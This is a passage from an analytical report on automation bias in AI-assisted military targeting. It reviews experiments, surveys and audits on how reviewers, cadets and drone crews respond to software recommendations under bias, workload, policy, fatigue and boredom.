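With the better system, reviewers would have to catch at least 60 per cent of the errors for the force to do no worse than before. A headquarters that tested only the software would see its accuracy rise from 90 to 95 per cent and might conclude that civilians were safer. To check, it would have to test the software and the reviewers together, for example by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers caught.

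The example depends on a steep fall in vigilance, but in experiments good aids have often improved results overall. In a laboratory study reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an imperfect aid were right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for people without one, even though the aid also caused them to miss things. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes an experiment in which a more reliable aid improved accuracy on difficult tasks and made no difference on easy ones. BrainFacts reports that AI raised clinicians' accuracy in reading knee scans from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and that researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

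So greater accuracy does not usually seem to be self-defeating. If the reviewers in the example had still caught 65 per cent of the errors, 17 or 18 wrong targets would have got through with the better system, fewer than with the old one. But a force can't assume that better software will mean fewer wrong strikes, because that depends on how the reviewers respond. The knee-scan study also suggests that as an aid improves, a larger share of the remaining mistakes may come from users trusting it.

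### Several reviewers, one check

Armed forces often respond to doubts about one person's judgement by adding a second reviewer. In the illustrative example, suppose a second reviewer examines everything the first one approved under the original system. If he works independently and also catches 80 per cent of errors, he stops 16 of the 20 wrong targets the first reviewer missed, and four pass. If he assumes that his colleague has already done the work and catches only 20 per cent, he stops four and 16 pass, even though the organisation chart is the same.

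A human check can fail partly because of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. In the strike on the truck, the analyst may forward the software's label because the intelligence cell will check it. The cell may forward the nomination because a lawyer will see it, and the lawyer may assume that the cell has settled the facts. The approving commander is reasonably reassured by three approvals, although all three rest on the same phone data and nobody has opened the informant's report.

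The first reviewer may also relax once she knows there is a second. If she then catches only 50 per cent of errors and he catches 20 per cent of the rest, 40 of the original 100 errors pass, twice as many as when she worked alone. Adding a second reviewer can therefore let more errors through, but only if the first reviewer's effort drops a lot.

Even two conscientious reviewers will probably let through more than the four errors expected if their checks were independent. The errors the first reviewer misses tend to be hard to spot, such as a farmer whose phone records resemble a fighter's, and a second reviewer looking at the same records will probably miss them too. He has a better chance of catching them if he uses a different source, or if he writes down his own view before he sees the label and the first reviewer's decision.

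### Seven minutes

These checks take time. Ten reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift without breaks or briefings have 7,200 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes for each of the 1,000 nominations. Searching for the informant's report on the farmer would take five of those 7.2 minutes. Reviewing every nomination twice would cut each review to 3.6 minutes unless the force doubled its staff. New software that produces 2,000 nominations a day would also leave the ten reviewers 3.6 minutes per nomination, the same effect as halving the staff.

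Reviewers who are short of time miss errors even if none of them trusts the software too much. If a proper check takes 12 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, the ten reviewers can carry out 600 proper checks and have to approve the other 400 nominations unread. If they choose the 600 at random, they will examine about 60 of the 100 wrong nominations and catch 48, so the other 52 pass. With 20 reviewers, every nomination gets a proper check and 20 errors pass.

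Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that the speed and scale of AI targeting systems increase the risk of automation bias and can reduce human control to "merely pressing a button". That risk is real, but a reviewer may press the button because she has 300 names left, even if she has no particular faith in the software. Someone watching her approve one name after another could not tell whether she was biased or only short of time. Bias and time pressure can also occur together. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift.

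### What each explanation predicts

*Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes automation bias to causes at the level of the user, the technical design and the organisation. For unlawful strikes, the dispute is mostly about whether the cause is the reviewer's bias, the reviewer's workload or the institution's policy. When a military force tries a remedy, the result should differ depending on which explanation is right.

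If individual bias is the main cause of errors, training reviewers to question the software should reduce them at any pace that leaves time for a check. If workload is the main cause, training should do little, and extra time or staff should help. If policy is the main cause, errors should depend on the approval rules. Reviewers told to approve every nomination above a certain score will approve the wrong ones too, however well trained and rested they are.

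The table applies these predictions to the original 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong. The figures are illustrative, and each case assumes only one cause is at work. The biased reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors until someone trains them. The overworked reviewers are the ten who need 12 minutes for each check. The third group has the time and skill to catch 80 per cent of errors, but has orders to approve every nomination above a score that all 1,000 exceed. The new rule requires reviewers to consult a second source, but the biased reviewers interpret it in light of the label, and the overworked ones have no extra time to open it.

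| Main cause | Wrong targets approved at the start | After training | After doubling the staff | After the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual bias | 70 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Workload | 52 | 52 | 20 | 52 |
| Policy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

Researchers disagree about how much training helps against automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) were more hopeful. Their review of 74 studies, *Automation bias*, lists training and an emphasis on users' accountability among the measures that might reduce it. In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help.

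The amount of training may also matter. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot come closest to the right balance. On that theory, a one-day course could turn sceptical reviewers into overconfident ones. The failure of a training programme is therefore weak evidence against individual bias as the cause. Researchers can test for this bias more directly by giving people the same advice and telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human analyst. If people follow the algorithm more readily when both sources are equally accurate, neither workload nor the approval rules can easily explain the difference.

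The evidence on workload is also mixed. Lyell and Coiera associated automation bias with cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, and Goddard and colleagues included workload and time pressure among the factors that influence it. Yet *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased automation bias errors. Lyell and colleagues also report that people who made omission errors had a lower cognitive load than others, perhaps because they had stopped thinking hard about the task. Given an extra five minutes, such a reviewer might spend them on something else. If extra staff do reduce errors, that doesn't rule out bias, because in Parasuraman and Manzey's model competing tasks help draw attention away from the software.

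Policy is easiest to identify as the cause of wrong approvals when a rule changes but the reviewers stay the same. If a command lowers the score needed for approval, and wrong approvals then rise among both fresh and tired reviewers, the new rule is the most likely cause. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that the use of Lavender, a system that Israel has used to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted more than operators' haste. They also observe that operating procedures can instruct people to follow a recommendation without thinking critically about it, in which case a reviewer who defers to the software is obeying orders.

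When a command lowers the score required to nominate a target, it usually gets more nominations, and reviewers have less time for each one unless the command adds more reviewers. An investigator who saw errors rise after such a change would need to know how many names each reviewer had handled before and after it, and which checks the command had told reviewers they could skip.

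## Experiments on people who receive target recommendations

Experimenters can change one thing at a time, such as whether the advice seems to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, whereas a command that lowers its approval score also changes its reviewers' workload. Experimenters also decide beforehand how often the advice will be wrong, so they know when participants should have ignored it. The main drawback is that participants know their decisions won't kill anyone.

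### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had done the same task in an earlier survey across nine countries.

Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, they did ten test rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some features partly or fully hidden. After most answers, a supposed teammate gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The experimenters randomly varied three things: whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst,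 whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could have checked the advice against a guide to the features. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

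These percentages understate how often wrong advice led to errors, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and accuracy in practice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Almost all of the rise comes from leaving out the trials with correct advice. About half the advice was wrong, so the unadjusted rates would be about 7.8 per cent for cadets (20 errors among some 258 wrong recommendations) and 18 per cent for civilians (143 among some 796).

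The cadets' education may explain the difference. West Point teaches every cadet about AI, and the cadets scored higher than the civilians on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with it. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. However, when the analysis controlled for other differences, participants' scores on the AI index did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, one might expect better-informed participants to have made fewer of these errors. West Point also selects its students, who may have been harder to sway before they arrived. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training was responsible.

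The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who would have scored about 50 per cent by guessing. Civilians who were guessing had good reason to listen to advice. The gap remained after the analysis was adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

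Another problem is that the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first reason is convincing with regard to skill at the task. The second is less convincing, because people who had spent two years catching a chatbot's mistakes might treat an algorithm's advice differently even if they understood AI no better. Testing a new sample of civilians in 2025 would have shown whether the gap mattered.

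According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more likely to trust faulty recommendations. The experiment could not test those pressures. The cadets were volunteers who filled in a survey, typically in 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit. The time limits put them under some pressure, but they had no reason to be afraid, had not worked a night shift, and had no commander asking for more targets. No one ordered them to follow the AI either. Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with whole teams could test the effect of such orders.

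### How often people reject correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also reported algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They concluded that whatever protected cadets from bad advice had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

That figure probably overstates how often people rejected a useful correction. The experimenters recorded aversion when the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, so the 229 trials recorded as aversion would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who had done well in practice. In many of these trials, the cadet had probably already given the same correct answer as the AI and had no reason to switch.

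Kahn and colleagues say this analysis covers only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but it appears to include advice that agreed with it too. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about four of every nine rounds, we would expect about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, close to the 516 they report. They also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that future officers reject good software.

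The figures for commission errors are more reliable because they count only people who changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They may be too low, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it and so had no correct answer to change. This would have happened more often among the civilians, who seem to have been less accurate, so the real gap between the groups could be wider than the published one.

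### People who know a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn tested their theory of how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it with about 1,000 civilian adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. As they had predicted, reliance was highest among people who knew a little about AI.

People with the least AI background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent for those at the top. For familiarity alone, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, the chance rose from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent.

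Half of the advice was right, so people who switched answers less often avoided some errors but left others uncorrected. There is some evidence that people who knew more about AI were also better at choosing when to switch. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, about 50 per cent of the changes made on an algorithm's advice were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

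However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI fully correctly, so the upper end of the curve is based on few people. The survey also compared people who already differed and did not train anyone. Someone who has programmed for ten years may be careful by temperament, and a week's course would not necessarily make a drone analyst as careful.

Participants who were better at the task also relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. An analyst who is good at reading drone video might therefore reject a wrong label even if she doesn't know how the software works.

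Participants also deferred to human advisers. When they were told that their teammate had been extensively tested and trained, they changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm. They preferred the algorithm only when both were still in testing. Among the cadets, the difference between human and AI advisers was not statistically significant. In the strike on the farmer's truck, the commander might have accepted "probable fighter" just as readily from a trusted colleague. If so, removing the software would not have prevented the mistake.

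### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger effects from advice that was no better than a coin toss. In the first of two experiments, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a screen. In the second, 423 American adults worked online with one of three virtual machines. The experimenters presented the task as a drone mission and showed participants pictures of children and of drone strike damage so that they would take it seriously.

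In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A tick on a photograph marked enemies, and a wavy line marked civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its own opinion, disagreeing half the time whether or not the participant was right. The participant answered again, heard the robot's reaction and decided whether to fire a missile.

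When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and the online participants 67.3 per cent. The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but in trials where the robot disagreed their final answers were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. When the machine looked nothing like a person and responded in a text box, people still reversed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements.

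Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and the robot said it could process this sort of imagery. The online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves. But participants had no evidence of its skill, because nobody told them whether any answer was right, and the robot had said it could make mistakes. A drone reviewer who never learns who was in a targeted truck similarly lacks feedback.

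The advice pushed people both towards and away from killing. Participants who first thought they had seen civilians were less likely to reverse their judgement than those who thought they had seen enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad recommendations to harm someone more than bad recommendations to hold fire. If that holds in real operations, experiments that count all reversals together would overstate how easily software can lead people to strike.

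The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people would have resisted the same random advice from a person. Holbrook and colleagues also acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military target detection, that it was not especially stressful, and that future studies should recruit people with relevant expertise.

Part of the gap between these reversal rates and the cadets' 8.3 per cent comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the cadets' figure probably includes cases where wrong advice matched their first answer. The tasks also differed, because the cadets could compare an aircraft's features with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory once the symbol had disappeared. An officer who cannot open the drone video or the informant's report is more like Holbrook's participants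 than the cadets.

Some people will follow an AI even to an answer that nobody would choose unaided. In a 2020 experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Nobody chose the person labelled C without AI advice. Among participants told that an AI had identified C, 35 per cent chose C, more than chose anyone else. Everyone who followed the AI said they trusted AI, and one wrote, "I think that advanced artificial intelligence cannot be wrong". These participants probably risked little by agreeing, and most of the others chose someone else.

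### When the software is usually right

Random advice makes errors easy to study, but a force would probably not keep using a targeting system that was wrong half the time. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used aids that were right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. In a "sensor to shooter" task, 18 participants chose which enemy unit to engage and which friendly unit to use. One version of the software organised the information for the decision, and three others recommended what to do.

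When the software was right, participants decided faster than without it. When it was wrong, the effect on accuracy depended on how reliable it usually was and what kind of help it gave. When the aid was 80 per cent reliable, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than faults in the version that only organised information. When it was 60 per cent reliable, both kinds of fault reduced accuracy. The researchers concluded that designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations should give users information or tools for inspecting the raw data.

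Eighteen people are too few to estimate how often a real targeting officer would be misled, but the comparison is useful because it concerns what the software puts on the screen. A system could show the officer the calls behind the farmer's nomination without the label "probable fighter", though this would not help if the display left out the farmer's work as a mechanic.

An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time still errs often enough to keep people wary. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues designed an experiment closer to the experience of someone who has come to trust a system. Participants used automation that worked correctly repeatedly before its first failure, when it gave either wrong advice or none. This design can also reveal omission errors, which the aircraft experiment could not do because participants who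 received no advice had no second chance to answer.

A targeting experiment might give officers several hundred correct nominations before the first wrong one. It would be expensive, since each participant would spend hours producing a single useful result. But short experiments with frequent errors may underestimate the risk from a system that is rarely wrong, because their participants have less time to get used to trusting it.

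### What officers say about trust, and what cadets do

Most experiments with serving officers have measured what they say they would trust, without testing whether they catch a wrong recommendation. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports a conjoint experiment he carried out in October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. In a conjoint experiment, a researcher describes imaginary systems, varies their features at random and works out which features change people's answers. The systems in this experiment helped leaders make strategic decisions, which is a very different task from reviewing a name on a target list. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

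*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier Modern War Institute article on battlefield systems, describes a survey experiment that varied nine features, including how forces would use the technology, with what results and under what oversight. Lushenko reports that service members overall questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal adversary. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

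These answers suggest that officers don't accept AI uncritically, but they can't show whether an officer would notice a wrong recommendation. An officer who says she would trust only a well-regulated system may still believe a wrong label from a system she thinks is well regulated.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which what 62 US military cadets said differed from what they did. For three months the cadets practised command-and-control tasks, including validating targets, with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from one in which all six million soldiers died and all the civilians lived to one in which all four million civilians died and all the soldiers lived.

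After the cadets had chosen, a robot or human adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets moved in that direction, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human, so the robot was about as persuasive as the person. Some cadets with a robot were openly sceptical of it, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

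The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and about half of the 30 returned exactly to their original choice. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so.

The dilemma does not measure automation bias, because it had no correct answer and presented a choice that no lawful targeting officer should face. It is still relevant to proportionality, where an adviser's framing could affect how much weight a commander gives to civilian deaths. It is also unclear why the cadets changed their answers. They all heard the two recommendations in the same order, and no group went without advice, so some may have changed simply because they were asked to reconsider. With only 21 people advised by a human,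 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the advisers.

The morality of the advice can also affect whether people follow it. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, describes a training scenario for drone operators in which participants were more willing to accept AI advice that respected ethical principles than advice that disregarded them. In military simulations covered by the same review, people lost trust in AI whose actions harmed civilians. This loss of trust could protect civilians if operators learn about the harm, but operators would not react this way to the death of someone who was afterwards labelled a fighter.

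### Remedies for following wrong advice

A remedy can reduce commission errors just by making people ignore the software more often. In a hypothetical example, software disagrees with a reviewer's first judgement 100 times and is right in 60 of them. She follows half of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. A general warning lowers that to a quarter. If her command instead gives her independent evidence that helps her tell good advice from bad, she follows three-quarters of the correct recommendations and a quarter of the wrong ones.

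| Situation | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| After a general warning | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| With independent evidence | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The warning and the evidence reduce commission errors by the same amount, but the warning leads her to reject 15 more correct recommendations. If some of those identified a target building as a clinic, civilians would be harmed because she rejected them. An experiment on a remedy therefore has to measure both commission errors and rejections of correct recommendations, and few of the targeting experiments do this well.

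**Information about testing.** The aircraft experiments come closest to measuring the effect of a warning. In the nine-country study, people followed an algorithm slightly less often when told it was still in testing. The cadets reacted more strongly, changing their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested source as for one still in testing. Comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded trust.

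In the experiment, though, the sources with extensive testing were no more accurate than the others. The cadets could not have known this, and paying attention to test results is sensible when the results are real. But their response means that a headquarters or a vendor could increase reliance on bad software by exaggerating how well it had performed. A warning that software is unproven should reduce commission errors, but it will also raise aversion if the software's advice is better than the warning suggests.

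None of these experiments randomly assigned military personnel to training and then measured both commission errors and aversion. The comparison between cadets and civilians is consistent with military education reducing commission errors, but selection could also explain the difference. The comparison gives no sign that education increases aversion, although the measure of aversion was poor. A military academy could run a better test quite cheaply by teaching half of a class about automation bias one term and the other half the next, and giving everyone the aircraft task between the two terms.

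**Explanations.** An explanation seems to help when it gives the user something to check, as in the earlier experiment in which people managing uncrewed vehicles benefited from seeing the reasons for the software's advice. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encouraged people to think critically about the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. For the officer reviewing the farmer's nomination, "frequent contact with known fighters" might sound like a reason, but she could not learn from it why they called.

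The wording of a recommendation may matter too. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 target-identification experiment, an automated teammate reported either what it "thinks" a target should be or that it had "marked" the target. Distrust was highest with "thinks", perhaps because the word led people to ask why, and the automation never explained its choices. Tentative wording could therefore make a reviewer more sceptical without helping her judge whether the recommendation is right. That would reduce commission errors in the same way as a general warning, but it could also increase aversion.

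**Judging before the advice appears.** Holbrook's experiments suggest that judging first offers limited protection. All participants gave their own answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and most still reversed their answer when it disagreed. The robot had also told the students that the final decision was theirs. But the experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so judging first may have prevented even more reversals. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before receiving advice, so those experiments leave the same question open.

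Holbrook and colleagues remain hopeful about such measures, partly because of an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals. It tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people stop and think. Some participants had to decide before seeing the software's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

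A reviewer's first judgement is probably more useful when she has evidence to base it on and can return to it later. If she has watched the video and written "unloading seed, no weapon seen", she has a specific reason to question the label "probable fighter". Investigators could also use her note to see what she believed before the software influenced her. But a reviewer with 300 names waiting could type "fighter" every time just to make the recommendation appear, so a force using this safeguard would need to compare first judgements with the evidence from time to time.

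## Studies of fatigue and workload in drone crews

The West Point cadets who identified aircraft typically finished in 12 minutes, while a Reaper crew may work for eight to twelve hours, often at night, with nothing happening for much of that time. Four conditions of the job could affect how crews handle a wrong recommendation: lack of sleep, boredom, overload and moral strain (distress about watching or causing deaths). People who write about drone crews often group these together as "stress" or "fatigue", but they have different causes, and in experiments some have made people rely less on software.

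### Shift work and sleep

In a 2005 roadmap, the Pentagon called crew duty periods "irrelevant to aircraft endurance", because a fresh crew could take over while the drone stayed in the air. The drones still needed crews overnight, so the US Air Force put the crews of the Predator, an armed drone that preceded the Reaper, on rotating shifts.

For *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (2008), Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 Predator pilots and sensor operators in December 2006. The crews flew missions over Afghanistan and Iraq from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Nearly half met a diagnostic threshold for daytime sleepiness, a level likely to harm their work and safety.

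A survey the year before had found these crews more fatigued and burnt out than the crews of a radar plane that was also in heavy demand. The squadron then had its pilots change shifts monthly instead of weekly, but a year later fatigue was essentially the same. Tvaryanas and colleagues tested other schedules in a computer model and found none that should work better. They blamed the fatigue on a staff shortage that left crews too little time to recover.

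The survey covered volunteers from one squadron about 20 years ago. It relied on self-reports and didn't measure the volunteers' decisions. Tvaryanas and colleagues cite a small 1998 study in which US Army drone crews were slower and worse at detecting and recognising targets at night, but this finding doesn't show whether they would have followed a wrong recommendation.

### Too few people for the missions

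The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that the shortage had continued. Its report *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) compares the number of posts the Air Force had authorised with the number of people it had assigned to them. The instructors in the table worked at the largest training unit for Reaper crews, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico.

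| Post | Date | Authorised | Filled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| Pilots | September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators | September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |
| Pilot instructors | September 2019 | 147 | 110 | 25% |
| Sensor operator instructors | September 2019 | 141 | 82 | 42% |

The Air Force added more than 400 pilots in four years but was still about a fifth short, because it kept authorising more posts as demand for drone flights grew quickly. It maintained 33 combat lines in 2008, each a near-continuous drone presence over one region, and 60 by 2015. GAO reported in a separate audit that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots had risen by 76 per cent since fiscal year 2013, while its requirement for fighter pilots had stayed about the same.

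The shortage also affected training. GAO found that Holloman's training squadrons had 63 per cent of their planned staff in March 2015. In June 2019 the Air Force suspended about 15 per cent of the course because it lacked instructors. New crews could therefore reach their squadrons with less practice, which matters because participants who were worse at the task in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also relied more on the AI.

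GAO also held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. Participants in 12 of the groups said it was hard to get enough sleep. Their shifts changed every five to eight weeks, although health staff at one base recommended changing them every three to four months so that the body could adjust. One participant described an internal survey in which people on night shifts were sleeping three or four hours and then flying combat missions for eight to twelve hours. Focus groups can't show how common such cases are, and GAO warned against generalising from them.

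Crew members are supposed to report when they haven't rested enough, and they may not fly until they have. But health officials at one base told GAO that drone crews often misreport their rest. A focus group agreed and said people didn't want to leave their work to colleagues. An investigator who relied on official rest records after a bad strike could conclude that a tired crew had been fit to fly.

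Staffing has improved since 2019. By June 2024, according to GAO, the Air Force had adopted a policy giving drone units time away from combat for training and leave. Officials said they had enough people because retention was high and requirements on crews had fallen. These audits counted pilots and sensor operators, so they don't show whether the analysts and lawyers who review nominations were also short-staffed.

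### Distress and moral strain

Participants in 13 of GAO's 14 focus groups said that witnessing or causing violence had harmed them psychologically. One participant contrasted F-16 pilots, who drop their bombs and leave, with drone crews, who may watch a target for 20 hours and then examine the bodies.

Surveys by US Air Force researchers suggest that working conditions were a more common source of stress. In a 2011 study that GAO recounts, Joseph Ouma, Wayne Chappelle and Amber Salinas found that crews most often cited long hours, low staffing, changing shifts, remote bases and awkward workstations. Chappelle and colleagues published a larger survey in 2014, with 1,094 replies from Predator and Reaper crews. About 11 per cent reported high distress, and fewer than 2 per cent had high levels of post-traumatic stress symptoms. The main stressors again included low staffing, extra duties, rotating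 shifts and long hours. People who fear for their careers may play down such symptoms, so the true rates could be higher.

These rates shouldn't be applied to every drone crew. Unlike crews who work shifts in Nevada, many Ukrainian crews fly small drones from close to the front, within range of enemy shelling.

Researchers have described how moral strain might change an operator's behaviour, but its effect on targeting decisions is mostly conjecture. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, which examines stress symptoms among Israeli drone operators, suggests that helplessness and stress could affect how they do their jobs. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of post-traumatic stress in military personnel, describes some operators who obsess over past decisions and others whose emotional detachment may be a form of moral disengagement.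 An operator who keeps thinking about an earlier strike might check the next target nomination more carefully, while a detached one might approve it without much thought, so a study that averages across operators could miss both effects.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. If crews involved in civilian deaths are more distressed than others, the deaths may have caused the distress. To tell whether the distress came first, researchers would need measurements from before the strike.

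### Experiments on sleep loss

*Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making study shows* (2009), from the University of Texas at Austin, describes an experiment in which 49 West Point cadets did a sorting task twice, 24 hours apart. Twenty-one of them went without sleep in between, which impaired their ability to make the quick judgements the task required. Targeting also requires such judgements, which combine several features at once and which a soldier may use to tell an enemy from a civilian.

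A crew may also have to cancel a strike after the commander has approved it, for instance when a family walks towards the target. Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes a Washington State University experiment which suggested that sleep-deprived people find it harder to adapt to the unexpected. Fatigue could therefore make it harder for a crew to carry out its duty to cancel an attack. Both experiments concern people's own judgement, though, and a tired person who distrusts hers could either rely more on the software or check it more carefully.

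In one experiment, people checked an automated aid's diagnoses more when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Each worked one session by day and another before dawn, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid was right every time until late in the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

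At night the students spent longer verifying the aid's diagnoses (22.7 seconds on average, compared with 19.6 by day) and looked at more of the relevant readings. This took more effort and slowed their responses to a less important task. They seem to have known they were impaired and to have tried to make up for it.

With 16 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, and one night without sleep isn't the same as months of poor sleep. The students had also been explicitly warned to check the aid, and could see the readings they needed with one click. An officer with a long queue may not be able to spend longer on each nomination, even if she wants to. Still, the result counts against assuming that a sleepy operator will follow a wrong recommendation more readily than a rested one.

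### Hours of dull supervision

Boredom is likely to become more common as operators each supervise several highly automated drones. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours while software did the scheduling, sometimes imperfectly. The system needed a response only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, an MIT thesis by Hart that Cummings supervised, describes a similar mission in which operators and an automated planner had to search for, track and destroy targets.

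Participants in the four-hour study were distracted almost half the time and found it harder to focus as the session went on. Even so, their reactions to the system's prompts generally became faster, and four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best performer scored only 1 per cent below the best, which he managed by switching his attention back to the task at intervals.

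So distraction didn't reliably lead to poor work. But operators know to look when they get a prompt, and a child who walks into the edge of the picture may not trigger one. An operator who checks back every few minutes could handle every scheduled task and still make an omission error by missing the child.

A two-hour experiment in Wohleber's *Vigilance and Automation* (2019) measured reliance on the software directly. Each of 131 students supervised four simulated drones. In the task closest to targeting, the software marked the tanks it classified as hostile in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in proportions and gun length. The student had 20 seconds to accept or reverse the recommendation before the request expired. The software was right 86.7 per cent of the time for about half of the students and 60 per cent of the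 time for the others.

With the less reliable software, accuracy on the strike decisions was fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students knew they were nearly done. Accuracy declined less with the more reliable software. In both groups, students let more requests expire after the first 45 minutes. They also accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as they tired, although the researchers had expected them to accept more to save effort.

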